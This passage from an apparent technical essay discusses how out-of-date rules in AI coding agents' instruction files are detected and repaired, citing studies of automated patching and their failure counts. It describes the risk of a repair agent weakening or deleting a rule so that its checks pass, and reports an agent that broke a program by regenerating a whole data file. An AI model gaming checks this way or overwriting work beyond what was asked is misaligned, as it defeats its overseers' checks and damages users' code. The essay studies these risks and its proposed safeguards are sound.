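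A checker can still collect evidence for whoever decides whether to change the line or the code. It could show the line, the code that contradicts it, the commit where they first differed, and any recorded reason for the rule. If a single commit replaced `requests` with `httpx` throughout the shop, the change was almost certainly deliberate, and a line that still recommends `requests` is out of date. If one new file breaks a rule that all the others follow, the new file is more likely to be wrong than the rule. If most of the code broke the rule from the start, the team has to say whether the rule is a goal the code has yet to meet. None of these signs is conclusive, but they would speed up the decision.

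With Xu and Wu's sentence in the file, agents follow the code whenever the two disagree, so no one has to decide which is right in each case. The sentence has the advantage of applying in every session, whereas a checker helps only when someone runs it and acts on the result. But following the code is wrong when the file describes a target the code hasn't met yet, and the sentence doesn't correct the file.

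### Letting agents make the repairs

Agents can write most of the corrections. Baek and colleagues had READU repair the 244 real errors it had found, and judged 217 of the patches (89%) correct. Another 11 were too complicated to judge with confidence, and 16 were failures:

| What went wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| The correction was incomplete | 5 |
| The patch changed the wrong thing or missed the cause | 5 |
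| The agent produced no usable patch | 4 |
| The patch removed or weakened useful text | 2 |

The 89% covers only alarms that people had already confirmed. If a team let the tool open a pull request for all 325 alarms, only about two-thirds of the pull requests would correctly fix an error that the commit had introduced. The share would be somewhat higher if older errors also counted.

Maintainers seem to value the reports. The researchers reported 66 errors, some of them from an earlier run. The maintainers of Linux, Spring Boot and TensorFlow confirmed all 44 errors reported to them and fixed 26. The other three projects hadn't replied.

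READU instructs its repair agent to prefer editing the documentation. That is reasonable for a README, which mostly describes what the software does. In an instruction file it could do damage, because the agent might "correct" a target rule by deleting it or adding an exception for the old code, and every check would then pass.

Prefect's workflow reduces this risk by proposing changes in a pull request, where someone can object. But people rarely discuss the substance of edits to these files, so a wrong repair could easily get through. *ContextCov* suggests that an agent blocked by a badly worded rule could propose a better version itself. Such a proposal needs especially careful review, because removing a correct rule would also unblock the agent. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, agents may add log entries freely but need explicit approval to edit a rule or a check.

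Knowing exactly what is out of date doesn't make a repair safe either. In one of Hsu and colleagues' sessions, Haiku correctly identified all 17 claims that were no longer supported. It then regenerated an entire data file and broke the program, which went from passing 520 of 576 hidden tests to passing none.

Automatic repair is easiest to justify when the check supplies the right answer. The count check printed the correct number, and the agent only had to copy it. Correcting the path of a moved folder is similar if Git shows where the folder went. An agent can also draft a new description of behaviour, but someone who knows the code should read it. For rules and security statements, it is safer for the agent to report the disagreement and leave both the file and the code unchanged until the team decides.
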